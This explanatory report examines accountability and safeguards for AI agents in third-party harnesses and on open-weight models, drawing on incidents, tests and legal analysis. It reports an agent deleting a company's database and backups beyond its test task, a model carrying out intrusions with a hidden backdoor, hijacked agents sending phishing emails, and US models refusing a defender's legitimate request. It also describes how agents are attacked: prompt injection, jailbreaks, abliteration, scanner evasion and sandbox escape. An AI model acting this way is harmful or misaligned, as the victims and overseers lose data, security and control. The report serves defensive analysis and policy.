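Ten days is quick compared with the 67-day average for insider incidents, but an agent can do a lot in that time. In one example from Anthropic's report, Claude took two to six hours to enter a database with stolen credentials, copy account details, create a hidden way back in and sort the stolen data by intelligence value. The human operator spent 5 to 20 minutes reviewing the results.

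Banning the accounts couldn't undo the break-ins. Anthropic found signs that the group had passed its access to other teams, who could continue without Claude. The victims had to find the intruders in their own systems and remove them, which made Anthropic's warnings especially valuable. Anthropic also couldn't follow the attackers if they moved to another company's model.

Owning Claude Code probably made it easier for Anthropic to reconstruct the sessions, although the company doesn't say how much it helped. The bans applied to accounts, so they would also have worked if the attackers had used a third-party harness on Anthropic's API. The improved cyber classifiers that Anthropic introduced afterwards would also work with such a harness. Even with its own harness, Anthropic could miss the connection between tasks because the attackers kept the overall plan in their own framework.

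### OpenClaw's flaws and slow updates

In January 2026, researchers found that a single click on a malicious link could give an attacker control of a user's OpenClaw agent. OSV's *GHSA-g8p2-7wf7-98mq* (2026), an entry in a public database of software flaws, explains that OpenClaw's control panel accepted a server address from the link without checking it. The panel then connected to that server and sent it the user's access token, which works like a password.

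According to Admin By Request, a security company, an attacker with the token could turn off confirmation prompts, escape the sandbox and run commands on the user's computer. OpenClaw released a fix on 29 January, less than 24 hours after receiving the report. It fixed a related flaw just as quickly in February.

A fix protects only users who install it, and many were slow to do so. On 9 February the security company SecurityScorecard published a scan that found 40,214 copies of OpenClaw exposed to the internet. Techzine's *Over 40,000 OpenClaw agents vulnerable* reports that attackers could take over 12,812 of them remotely and that most ran versions older than the fix.

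The name an exposed copy displays gives a rough idea of its age, because OpenClaw was previously called Clawdbot and then Moltbot. Eleven days after the fix, 78% of the exposed copies still displayed one of the old names, according to *SecurityScorecard STRIKE Report Analysis (Feb 2026)* (2026). Some of the remaining 22% may have been out of date too. But people who leave a control panel open to the internet are probably less careful than other users, so a smaller share of all users may have lacked the fix.

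The same analysis disputes SecurityScorecard's claim that OpenClaw is exposed to the internet by default. According to the analysis, the ordinary installation accepts connections only from the user's own machine, while the Docker version, which runs in a container, accepts them from a wider network.

Users did respond to the publicity. *What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not* (CyberDesserts, 2026) reports that the number of exposed copies fell from 135,000 at its February peak to 63,070 on 31 March. The two counts come from different scanning companies, so the size of the fall is uncertain. The fall also doesn't show how many people installed the fix, since users can hide an old copy from the internet without updating it.

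Keeping up with OpenClaw's fixes would have been a lot of work. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (2026) counts 470 security advisories between 31 January and 15 April, including 150 in the last 12 days of February, while developers were still merging fixes for the previous group. By 15 May the total had reached 602, according to *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (2026). That is an average of nearly six a day, so somebody who updated weekly would have faced about 40 new advisories each time. The number is high partly because many researchers were examining a popular open-source program, and similar flaws in a closed product might have stayed hidden for longer.

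People can install OpenClaw without giving its maintainers their contact details, so other organisations had to pass on the warnings. The University of Toronto's *OpenClaw vulnerability notification* described the one-click flaw. In March the Western Australian government's security centre issued a notice about a critical flaw that could give an attacker administrator rights (WASOC's *OpenClaw Authentication Bypass and Privilege Escalation*). The centre had received no reports of exploitation in the state. Someone running OpenClaw at home might not have seen either notice.

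OpenClaw's own emergency controls also had faults. GCVE (2026), another public database of flaws, records that before version 2026.3.31, replacing an access token didn't end connections that were already open. A user who replaced a token because they suspected it was stolen could therefore leave the attacker connected.

### Malicious add-ons for OpenClaw

Users can extend the OpenClaw agent with skills, which are packages of instructions and code from the ClawHub marketplace. A skill can use any files, passwords and tools that the agent can. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover Over 200 Malicious Skills on OpenClaw Distributing Password-Stealing Malware* (2026) reports that researchers found more than 230 harmful skills between 27 January and 1 February. Many imitated useful tools, such as cryptocurrency trading programs.

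Koi (2026), a security company, initially found 341 malicious skills among 2,857 on ClawHub. By 16 February, its count had risen to 824 among more than 10,700, although the share had fallen from about 12% to less than 8%.

OpenClaw responded in February by scanning every skill with VirusTotal, a malware-detection service owned by Google (The Hacker News' *Malicious ClawHub Skills* (2026)). VirusTotal compares each skill with known threats and uses a language model to examine what the skill's code does. OpenClaw blocks skills that the scan classifies as malicious, adds a warning to suspicious ones and rescans every skill daily. OpenClaw acknowledged that scanning was "not a silver bullet", since a harmful instruction written in ordinary language may not resemble known malware.

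Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found five malicious skills that had got past these checks between February and May. One, omnicogg, hid its attack in a file with 22 megabytes of padding, because many scanners skip very large files. Another security company had disclosed this skill in March, but people could still download it in mid-May. After Unit 42 reported the five skills, OpenClaw deleted them and banned their publishers.

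Removing a skill from ClawHub doesn't necessarily clean the machines where people have installed it. Unit 42 found that some earlier skills had created scheduled tasks that kept contacting the attacker after the user removed the skill. Another skill downloaded a new list of financial products whenever the agent used it, so its publisher could change the agent's recommendations after the original scan.

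Better scanning may help, but current scanners often disagree. In *After the Party*, Xiong and Zhang (2026) compared three scanners on 61,990 skills and found disagreement on 23,702 (38%). After people checked a sample, Xiong and Zhang estimated that the scanners detected between 22% and 61% of the truly harmful skills. Until version 2026.3.31, OpenClaw also let users install an add-on when its security scan had failed, as a separate GCVE entry records.

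OpenClaw's problems were harder to contain because each user controlled their own copy and had to update and clean it themselves. OpenClaw released a fix for the one-click flaw within a day, so that flaw isn't evidence that outside builders fix problems more slowly than labs. A first-party harness can also go out of date when it is installed on a user's computer. An independent company can run a harness on its own servers as easily as a lab can, and updates then reach every user at once.

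### The PocketOS deletion

In the PocketOS case, four companies each controlled part of what went wrong. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 generated the deletion call, Cursor's harness passed it on, and the cloud host Railway carried it out. PocketOS had assigned the task and kept its backups where the same call could delete them.

A check before the command ran could have prevented the deletion. Cursor could have added one, and Railway could have delayed volume deletions or required separate approval for them. Railway was particularly well placed to do this because its rule would have protected customers whatever harness or model they used.

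The account of the deletion comes from PocketOS's chief executive, so it is better evidence of what the customer experienced than of how to divide the blame. The agent's statement that it had violated its guardrails doesn't show how to divide the blame either, because a model can write a convincing confession without revealing what caused its behaviour. The model also can't compensate anyone for the damage.

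Anthropic has since published a general guide by Clinton that bears on responsibility, though it doesn't discuss PocketOS. Clinton argues that an employee who uses an agent at their keyboard is accountable for the outcome, as for anything else done with their credentials. A program with its own narrow permissions is also fairly easy to assign to an owner. Clinton finds accountability ambiguous when an agent uses a person's access in systems that the person isn't watching. This last case describes PocketOS quite well, since the agent's task was confined to a test environment.

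Clinton recommends that companies worried about losing a database remove the agent's ability to delete anything. This works well when an agent has a fixed list of tools, such as reading and drafting documents. Removing that ability is harder with a coding agent, which can often run any command on the user's machine. Clinton acknowledges that this makes Claude Code riskier, because an agent could delete a live system through an engineer's own command-line tools. The database host or cloud company needs to enforce the limit for such an agent.

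If the agent had run in Claude Code, Anthropic could have corrected the approval rules as well as the model, though the data would have been no easier to recover. Because the agent ran in Cursor, any changes to the harness were up to another company.

### Recalling a model

The lab that serves a model can act against one customer or against everyone who uses the model. It can block one user's safety identifier, or revoke an API key, which stops every agent that depends on it.

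The model developer can also add a safeguard to its servers. The safeguard then applies to every harness that calls the model, without builders having to install an update. The most drastic option is to withdraw the model altogether.

Anthropic used both of these broader measures in June 2026. On 12 June, three days after it released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US government ordered it to suspend access by foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company had to disable both models for all customers to comply. It had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Its other models remained available.

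The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that less capable models could find the same flaws, and that every model Anthropic tested, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, could reproduce the demonstration.

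Anthropic argued that a narrow jailbreak didn't justify recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people, and that applying the same standard to every company would stop nearly all new releases. It supported letting the government block unsafe models, but only through a transparent legal process based on technical facts. Anthropic had an obvious interest in getting its product back on sale, but if weaker models could do the same things, withdrawing Fable 5 would have done little to stop an attacker.

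Access returned in stages:

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| 12 June | Anthropic disabled both models for all customers |
| 26 June | The government approved the return of Mythos 5 to certain US organisations |
| 30 June | The government lifted the export controls |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's API and its own products, including Claude Code |

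Fable 5 was therefore unavailable for almost 19 days. Bove (2026) confirmed its return in Fortune and noted that the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, had also announced the change. For customers who used the model through Amazon, Google or Microsoft, Anthropic promised only to restore access as quickly as possible.

Before the model returned, Anthropic trained a new classifier to block the technique in the Amazon report. Anthropic says the classifier worked in over 99% of cases. The company applied it to requests for Fable 5 from both first-party and third-party harnesses. When the classifier blocks a request, Anthropic notifies the user and sends the request to Claude Opus 4.8 instead. The classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding, and builders of third-party harnesses can't turn it off to avoid these errors.

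### The cost to products that depend on the model

Because Fable 5 had a single point of control, one order suspended it in every harness within hours. That would be extremely useful if a model turned out to be dangerous. But Anthropic couldn't separate the users the order covered from everyone else, so it cut off everyone, including legitimate users such as hospitals. It also had to comply even though it disagreed with the reason for the order. A government can't recall an open-weight model this way once people have downloaded it.

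Bike4Mind, whose software relies on other companies' models, describes having a model "pulled out from under us". Its *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* says that Bike4Mind designs its product so that it can swap models. The company also keeps a copy of Anthropic's safety documentation, because it had built on the model's safeguards as well as its abilities.

Replacing a model can introduce new risks even if nothing else changes. Clinton describes an agent that Anthropic used to investigate technical failures. In November 2025 the company upgraded the agent from Claude Opus 4 to Opus 4.5 without changing its tools, permissions or instructions. The new model found the cause of a failure and, because no person had arrived, asked another agent to write a repair. A person reviewed the repair before it reached the live system, so the new behaviour did no harm. But a builder who must replace a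 model overnight may not have time to find such changes in behaviour.

Fable 5 had been available for only three days when it was suspended, so few products could have come to depend on it, and most customers could return to the model they had used the week before. The disruption could have been much worse after a year, when far more products would have been affected and some might no longer have worked well with an older model.

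The order also raised a problem for companies that build on a lab's API. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a guide to the order from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, advises AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need to check users' nationality. A lab can't check nationality alone if another company holds the user accounts. Better records from harness builders might allow a more limited suspension, but users would have to give up more personal information.

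OpenAI also came under pressure, receiving a request to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). A builder that keeps a second lab's model in reserve is protected against one company's failure, but perhaps not against a government that restricts several labs at once. An open-weight model would be a safer reserve in that respect.

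### Where owning the harness saves time

A lab can ban an account, revoke a key, add a classifier or withdraw a model as quickly for a third-party harness on its API as for its own product. These were the main measures Anthropic took in the espionage case and the Fable 5 suspension.

Owning the harness should save a lab the most time when someone needs to find out what an agent did, disconnect it from a tool or correct a faulty approval rule. The lab doesn't have to ask another company for logs or wait for its updates, and can usually contact the affected user directly. These advantages are strongest when the lab also runs the harness on its own servers. If the harness runs on the user's machine, the lab may still have to wait for the user to install the fix.

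An independent builder with a hosted product has many of the same powers over its own harness. It can disconnect a tool or release an update for all its users at once, and move them to another lab's model if necessary. But it does not control the model, so the builder and the lab may need to exchange evidence within minutes to respond well to a serious incident. They would need to agree in advance whom to contact and which records they can share.

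The shop would still need its backup to recover its customer records, but it can limit the loss by making sure someone on duty knows how to cut off the agent's access to the database.

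## Independent harnesses on open-weight models

When a harness runs on downloaded weights, the agent's requests never reach the model's developer. The developer therefore loses every safeguard that depends on its servers or customer accounts.

Suppose the shop's dismissed employee has an open-weight model at home and asks an agent to break into the shop's database. The developer can't scan the request, because the text stays on the employee's computer. It has no account to ban and no way to check who the employee is. Without logs, it can't connect this request with last week's questions about the shop's backups. If the developer later learns that its model is dangerously good at such attacks, it can publish a safer version, but it can't recall the employee's copy.

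The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) calls these losses permanent in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, its 2026 comparison of open and closed models. The developer's last chance to limit a model's use is therefore the decision to release it. Before releasing Beam, its first open-weight model, Reflection AI assessed whether the model could help with biological, chemical or cyber attacks or escape human control (*Beam Model Technical Report*, 2026). It rated each risk "Limited", meaning that Beam adds little to the threat from comparable open-weight models. However, if every developer compares its model with those already available, many small increases in risk could add up to a large one without any release failing the test.

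### What remains after the download

Safety training stays in the weights, so the model may still refuse the employee's request. But anyone who has the weights can change them, and AISI says this often makes refusal training easy to reverse. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), mentions "abliteration", a way of removing a model's tendency to refuse. CAISI therefore treats the results of its own refusal tests, which use only prompts, as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model.

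People who want to misuse open-weight models may not need to change anything. The models rarely refused when AISI's testers gave them hacking tasks. DeepSeek V4 Pro occasionally refused, but the testers got past this by retrying a few times.

Safety training is more dependable when the user is honest. An honest shop, for example, has no reason to remove the training, which can still help the shop's agent ignore an instruction hidden in a delivery note. People often compress open-weight models to run them on cheaper hardware, but this needn't weaken the training. Beam refused or redirected 88.9% of harmful requests at full precision and 88.5% in its most compressed version.

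A model's licence can forbid harmful uses, but it can't stop an agent from running a harmful command. To enforce the licence, the developer would have to discover the violation and identify the person responsible, without records of how that person used the model. The harness's sandbox and approval prompts work with any model, as long as whoever controls the machine leaves them on.

### Hosting companies

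Many of the strongest open-weight models are too large for a home computer. Beam has 501 billion parameters, compared with 27 billion in the Qwen model that NVIDIA recommends for a good graphics card. Most people who want a model of Beam's size will have to rent computing power, which gives another company some control.

| How the user runs the model | Who receives the prompts | Which outside company can cut off the user |
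|---|---|---|
| The model developer's own API | The developer | The developer |
| Another company's API | The hosting company | The hosting company |
| The user's own copy on rented servers | Normally only the user | The cloud company, by shutting down the servers |
| The user's own hardware | Only the user | None |

A hosting company that offers the model through an API could do much of what a lab does, such as scan prompts, keep logs, check customers' identities and close accounts. But if one host bans a customer, the customer can use the same model through another. The model's developer also can't enforce a rule like Anthropic's 30-day retention on people who run their own copies.

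Safeguards may also differ between hosts. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on rented servers. CAISI warns that tests through Z.ai's API or another host could give different results, especially on security. A business that chooses a host because the model did well in a published test should therefore repeat the test on that host.

### How open-weight agents behave in tests

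Early results were poor. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* summarises September 2025 tests comparing three DeepSeek models with four US models. Agents running R1-0528, the most secure of the three, were on average 12 times as likely as agents on leading US models to follow malicious instructions that diverted them from their task. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details. Ticong's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (2025) reports that in one of these tests, DeepSeek R1 tried to send out security codes 37% of the time, compared with 4% for the US models.

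GLM-5.2 did much better in July 2026, when CAISI tested it in a simulated office with attacks hidden in emails, calendar events and documents. From 31 public attacks, CAISI chose the one that had worked best against each model in earlier trials. None hijacked GLM-5.2. CAISI then used an automated system to develop attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 resisted these attacks for longer than the other open-weight models but not as long as the closed US models.

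The closed models ran with their developers' usual safeguards, while GLM-5.2 had no protection beyond its training, as it would on a user's own servers. This is a fair comparison of what users get, but it doesn't show how much of the closed models' advantage comes from better training and how much from extra checks on the API.

A model that resists hijacking may also still help a malicious user. GLM-5.2 refused most of the 30 requests with a clearly malicious cyber purpose, but it refused none of the ten tasks that asked it to develop exploits as an agent.

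The difference between open-weight and closed models is less consistent when people carry out the attacks. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a competition in which 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts to hijack agents running 13 models. To succeed, an attack usually had to make the agent take a harmful action and hide it from the user. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest attack success rate, at 0.5%. Open-weight models were generally more vulnerable, with Kimi K2 at 4.8%, but Google's closed model Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest rate, at 8.5%. The researchers later ran a collection of successful attacks against all the models. About half worked on the open-weight Qwen3 VL and about half on Amazon's closed Nova 1 Premier.

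Reflection tested newer open-weight models in November 2026. It ran Beam and ten others in its own harness, Mirror, and planted a message in the results of their tool calls. The message was made to look like it came from the user and asked the agent to do something else first, such as forward a security code. Reflection repeated the test after adding a short policy to Mirror's instructions to treat tool results as data and take instructions only from the user. In a separate misuse test, an AI system played a malicious user who started with a legitimate request and pursued a harmful goal over up to 15 turns.

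| Model | Hijacked without the policy | Hijacked with the policy | Complied in the misuse test |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.0% | 0.0% | 4.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 7.0% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.1% | 0.0% | 9.8% |
| Beam | 3.1% | 0.3% | 14.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 17.9% | 0.5% | 52.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 32.5% | 5.2% | 47.0% |
| Inkling 1T | 43.4% | 1.1% | 37.0% |

Open-weight models differ enormously. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash also did much better than V4 Flash on both tests, so results for an older model may be a poor guide to its successor. Only people who switch to the new version benefit from the improvement.

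These models may still be vulnerable despite the zeros, because Reflection used the same message against every model, whereas a real attacker would adapt it after a failure. In Reflection's two hijacking tests, at most 2.3% of attacks succeeded against DeepSeek V4 Pro, but most of the attacks in *ActBench* succeeded against the same model.

### Separating the model from the harness

Mirror is a third-party harness for every model in the table except Beam. Adding a policy of a few sentences to it cut the success rate of attacks on Inkling 1T from 43.4% to 1.1%, and the agent completed just as many ordinary tasks. A harness builder with no influence over a model's training can therefore make up for much of the model's weakness, at least against a simple attack. The policy was less effective for GPT-OSS-120B, OpenAI's open-weight model. In Reflection's second hijacking test, 11.6% of attacks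 on that model still succeeded.

Outside harnesses also vary in their effect on closed models. In *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?*, GPT-5.2 complied with 2% of plainly harmful requests by itself, 72% inside a harness called DrugAgent, and 2% or fewer inside another called STELLA. OpenAI trained the model and third parties wrote both harnesses, so ownership can't explain the difference between the harnesses.

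Openness alone does not determine how safely a model behaves. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026) compared agents running 12 models. The open-weight Llama-3.3-70B had the highest rate of unsafe behaviour, but the closed models Doubao-Seed-1.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash were also in the worst group. The open-weight GLM-5.1 behaved more safely than all the others except the Claude models.

Small open-weight models built specifically to operate a computer may be a greater concern. *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (2026) gave such models ordinary instructions in situations where following them would cause harm. The models carried out more than 90% of the harmful tasks on average and never explicitly refused.

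*SEAM* (2026) used tasks in which an agent had to piece together the danger from what appeared on its screen. Open-weight models and some flagship models on APIs took the harmful action in 70.9% to 91.6% of tasks when they acted without reasoning first, but in 17.5% to 51.9% when they reasoned. Whoever sets up the agent can often turn reasoning on or off. Five proprietary configurations took the harmful action in at most 3.6% of tasks, but three of them had low rates partly because they did little at all, completing only 24.2% to 65.5% of the harmless versions.

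### Misuse without a provider watching

In July 2026 Unit 42 described an attacker who had connected a DeepSeek model to Hermes Agent, an open-source harness. The attacker sent instructions through the messaging app Telegram. The agent searched for known software flaws, looked for published code that could exploit them and chose which ones to try.

The agent's independent attacks were not very successful. *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI to Orchestrate Vulnerability Exploits* (Poireault, 2026) lists three flaws that it tried and failed to exploit by itself. The attacker stole data by manually exploiting a flaw in a Citrix product, but didn't take complete control of any target. The model seems to have helped mainly by quickly finding opportunities for somebody who already had the skills to use them.

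Unit 42 discovered the operation because the agent mistakenly started a file server in its own home directory, which exposed its settings, target lists and session logs to the internet. These files gave researchers an unusually complete record, including the attacker's instructions to the model. A more careful attacker would have left only the traces that any hacker leaves on a victim's systems, which may not show that an AI model took part.

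The exposed files also included API keys, according to *AI Runs the Hack* (Paganini, 2026), so the attacker may have used DeepSeek through a company's servers rather than running a private copy. If so, that company had a chance to detect the attacks, and the case is weaker evidence about models that nobody monitors.

Other reports suggest that such use is widespread. Bloomberg's *China’s Hackers Use DeepSeek for Attacks, Researchers Say* (2026) cites a finding by the Taiwanese security firm TeamT5 that Chinese state-affiliated groups had more than doubled their attacks since they began using AI. But TeamT5 couldn't always identify the model, and the increase could have other causes. Without a provider's records, investigators have to infer what the model did from the attack itself.

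### The displacement argument

Some people argue that strict controls on lab APIs can reduce oversight. If a lab blocks a request, demands identification or insists on keeping data, the customer may move to an open-weight model. The lab can then no longer monitor that customer, who may be someone whose misuse it could have caught or an honest user whose agent might go wrong.

The clearest example comes from Hugging Face, which wanted an AI model to analyse an attack after OpenAI's test agents broke into its systems in July 2026. *Chinese open-source model helps US system rein in rogue agent* (Chen, Tao and Chen, 2026) relays a Reuters report that leading US models refused because they couldn't distinguish a defender from an attacker. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 instead. The article appeared in the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper with an interest in promoting Chinese models, but the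 account is consistent with security workers' reports of false flags from OpenAI's monitor.

Businesses that can't let a lab keep their data have a similar reason to leave, although the labs' newer zero-retention options should make this less common.

The evidence that controls drive criminals away is weaker. The attacker in Unit 42's case also set up several other Chinese models and briefly tried Claude Code and Codex. Unit 42 thought the attacker seemed to be comparing products, and didn't report that a refusal or ban had forced a switch. TeamT5 says DeepSeek is popular with Chinese hackers because it performs well and is easy to customise.

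Price is another possible reason. AISI estimated that a long simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. To measure displacement, researchers would need to follow the same users before and after a lab tightened its rules, and none of these reports does that.

Displacement also does less harm if the open-weight model is much less capable. Estimates of the gap vary:

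| Source and date | What it compared | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best open-weight and closed models, general ability | 4 months on average |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro with earlier closed models, cyber ability | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 with earlier closed models, cyber ability | 6 to 7 months |

AISI had found that open-weight models trailed closed models in cyber skills by 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. The newer figures come from AISI's tests and from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a collection of findings by a research group that tracks AI progress. GPT-6 Astra was released in September 2026. If a gap of 6 to 7 months persists, an open-weight model could match its cyber skills by about April 2027. AISI cautions that its results don't predict whether open-weight models will repeat the large jumps that closed models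 made in 2026.

A gap of several months can matter a great deal. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable US models. It finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards never stopped it from trying. The network had no active defenders, so real companies would usually be harder to attack.

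Open-weight models can do serious damage even before they catch up. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could study security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet delivered to users, and turn them into working attacks for about $1,000 each. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 complex attack scenarios at least once in tests by the security firm Irregular.

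The displacement argument is therefore probably strongest for honest customers. A law firm can do most of its work with a model that is four months behind, so it could easily switch to avoid a strict retention rule. An attacker who needs the best available model loses more by leaving, and the delay gives defenders time to fix weaknesses. This is a reason to make closed models easier for verified defenders to use, but not to drop the controls on everyone else.

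### The case for running an open-weight model

Privacy is the strongest reason to accept the loss of the developer's safeguards. A hospital that runs an agent on its own servers doesn't have to trust a lab's promises about how long the lab keeps patients' records or who can read them. AISI also points out that no provider can change or withdraw the model the way Anthropic had to with Claude Fable 5.

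Open weights also let outsiders inspect a model and run experiments that an API prevents, though having the weights doesn't make a model easy to understand. AISI uses open weights for some of its safety research, and Reflection argues that researchers who can examine and attack its models will help make them safer.

A deployer can use the same access to build its own monitoring for an open-weight model. It can record the model's activations and full reasoning, which OpenAI's API withholds for Astra, and stop the model before a proposed command reaches the harness. It can also keep these records with the log of what each command did. With a closed model, neither the lab nor an outside harness builder normally has both the records and the log.

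Few organisations may be able to run their own monitor well, because they need someone to set it up, investigate its flags and install a better model when one comes out. A bank may have a security team for this, but a shop probably doesn't. If the shop runs an open-weight agent without a monitor, it gains privacy but may have nobody watching the agent.

People also disagree about whether openness helps defenders more than attackers. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, of the non-profit SaferAI, replies that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. Hugging Face's experience supports Delangue, but it is an AI company with the staff and equipment to use an open-weight model during an attack.

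## Who answers for a third-party agent

When an agent does harm, somebody may have to explain what went wrong, pay for the damage and change the product. It isn't obvious who that should be if a lab trained the model, another company wrote the harness and a shop set the permissions. Customers and regulators could better judge each company's part if companies published how they tested their agents, but few do.

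### What agent developers disclose

In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, published in February 2026, Staufer, Feng and colleagues looked for safety information on 30 widely used agents. They used public documents and correspondence with developers to fill in 45 fields for each agent, on subjects such as approval rules, sandboxing and outside testing. They didn't test the agents. Developers had four weeks to correct their entries, but the developers of only four agents sent substantive comments.

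For 25 of the 30 agents, the researchers found no internal safety results, and for 23 they found no information on third-party testing. Eight of the 45 fields dealt directly with safety, and 135 of the 240 entries in those eight fields were empty. Agents that automate business processes had the largest share of empty entries (66%), followed by browser agents (60%) and chat agents (44%).

The AI Agent Index's website identifies 13 agents with frontier levels of autonomy. According to the index's *Further Details*, developers disclosed safety evaluations of the agent itself for only four of them: ChatGPT Agent, Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. All four come from model developers (OpenAI, Anthropic and Google).

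A lab that owns the harness can test the finished agent more easily than a company that supplies only part of it. HubSpot's Breeze, for example, runs only OpenAI's models and lets businesses build their own agents from templates. These businesses can't inspect the model, and they may use their agents in ways HubSpot can't anticipate. HubSpot had an outside company try to break into Breeze, but Staufer and colleagues found no published methods or results.

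Owning both the model and the harness doesn't guarantee openness, though. Claude Code was the only agent with information in all eight safety fields. Moonshot AI, which trains its own Kimi models, had information in only one, as did Manus. A company's size and the laws where it operates may matter as much as ownership.

An empty field also doesn't prove that an agent is unsafe. Staufer and colleagues wrote "None found" when they found no public information and reserved "None" for confirmed absence. A company may test its agent thoroughly and share the results only with customers. The researchers could have missed documents in languages other than English and Mandarin. Their list describes the market at the end of 2025 and doesn't include Cursor or OpenClaw.

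Disclosure also does not prove that an agent is safe. Codex has a published safety evaluation, yet in *V3AST-Bench* it caused harm on more tasks than three third-party harnesses running the same OpenAI models. Publication is still useful, even when the results are bad, because it makes a company's claims easier to check.

Information about a model can't replace information about the agent built on it. Leon Staufer, quoted in the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, criticizes many developers for treating safety as settled once they have dealt with the underlying model and publishing little about the agent. The experiments with scientific harnesses support his criticism, because a buyer who had read only GPT-5.5's own results would not have known how much more easily attacks succeeded inside a harness.

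### The problem of many hands

Staufer and colleagues conclude that layered supply chains leave no single organisation clearly responsible. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands, in which several parties contribute to a harm, but each controls only part of its cause and can blame another. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, add that knowledge is divided in the same way, so nobody has a complete view of the risk.

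The PocketOS deletion fits this description. Anthropic could argue that it doesn't control which commands Cursor lets through. Cursor could argue that the model disregarded written instructions, and Railway could argue that the request arrived with a valid credential. PocketOS could argue that it had assigned a routine task in a test environment. Each argument has some merit, but none helps the rental businesses that used PocketOS. The OECD lists lost reservations and customer records among the harms, and those businesses had probably never dealt with Anthropic, Cursor or Railway about the software.

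Railway made the clearest public response. The Tom's Hardware article *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* reports that Railway restored the data and extended its policy of delaying deletions by 48 hours. Tom's Hardware found no comparable statement from Cursor or Anthropic. Those companies may have made changes without announcing them, but other customers couldn't tell.

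*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) draws on earlier legal work which argues that a party needs both knowledge and control before it can fairly answer for a risk. A model's developer knows how the model tends to fail but not what each customer will use it for. The customer, who does know the use, may never hear about the failures because suppliers keep them confidential or haven't noticed them.

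Some risks arise only when somebody combines the parts. In the PocketOS case, each company could have tested its own part and found nothing alarming.

### Where the duty could sit

There are good reasons to place the main duty on the model developer. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, point out that model developers are few, have great market power and keep control of the systems they release. A correction to the model also reaches every product built on it. Gardhouse and colleagues give the example of a model that repeats sensitive training data, a problem its developer can fix more reliably than hundreds of separate builders can.

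Financial liability could encourage developers to make such corrections. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes two legal routes that scholars have proposed. Under product liability, a developer would pay for harm from a defective design. Under unjust enrichment, a court could make the developer give up profits it had earned unfairly at others' expense.

Foreseeability limits a developer's responsibility but doesn't remove it. The usual objection to holding developers responsible is that they can't foresee every use of a general-purpose product. Wang and colleagues note that the law doesn't hold telephone makers liable for crimes people plan by phone. Anthropic could hardly have known where PocketOS kept its backups, but it could foresee that coding agents would sometimes delete the wrong thing, and its own security guide recommends removing an agent's ability to delete.

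Others would put more of the duty on whoever is closest to the agent's use. Wang and colleagues recommend that regulators generally target applications and their consequences, because the same model can write children's stories or screen tenants. A shop, for example, knows which customer records its accountant needs, and no lab can learn that from testing. But such businesses are often smaller and less technically skilled than their suppliers. Gardhouse and colleagues note that in the United States, software companies have passed risks on to users who had little practical control over those risks.

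*Delegation Rights* (2026) proposes holding responsible the party best placed to prevent, monitor or control a risk. Under this rule, an agent's provider would answer if the agent exceeded its authorisation, ignored a withdrawn permission or kept no logs. The platform on which the agent acts would answer for careless authentication, and the account holder for malicious instructions or for knowingly overriding a required warning.

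Economists argue that the law should place liability for accidents on the party that can reduce the expected harm most cheaply, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies this argument to agents. If several parties can reduce the harm, any party that bears none of its cost will probably do too little to reduce it.

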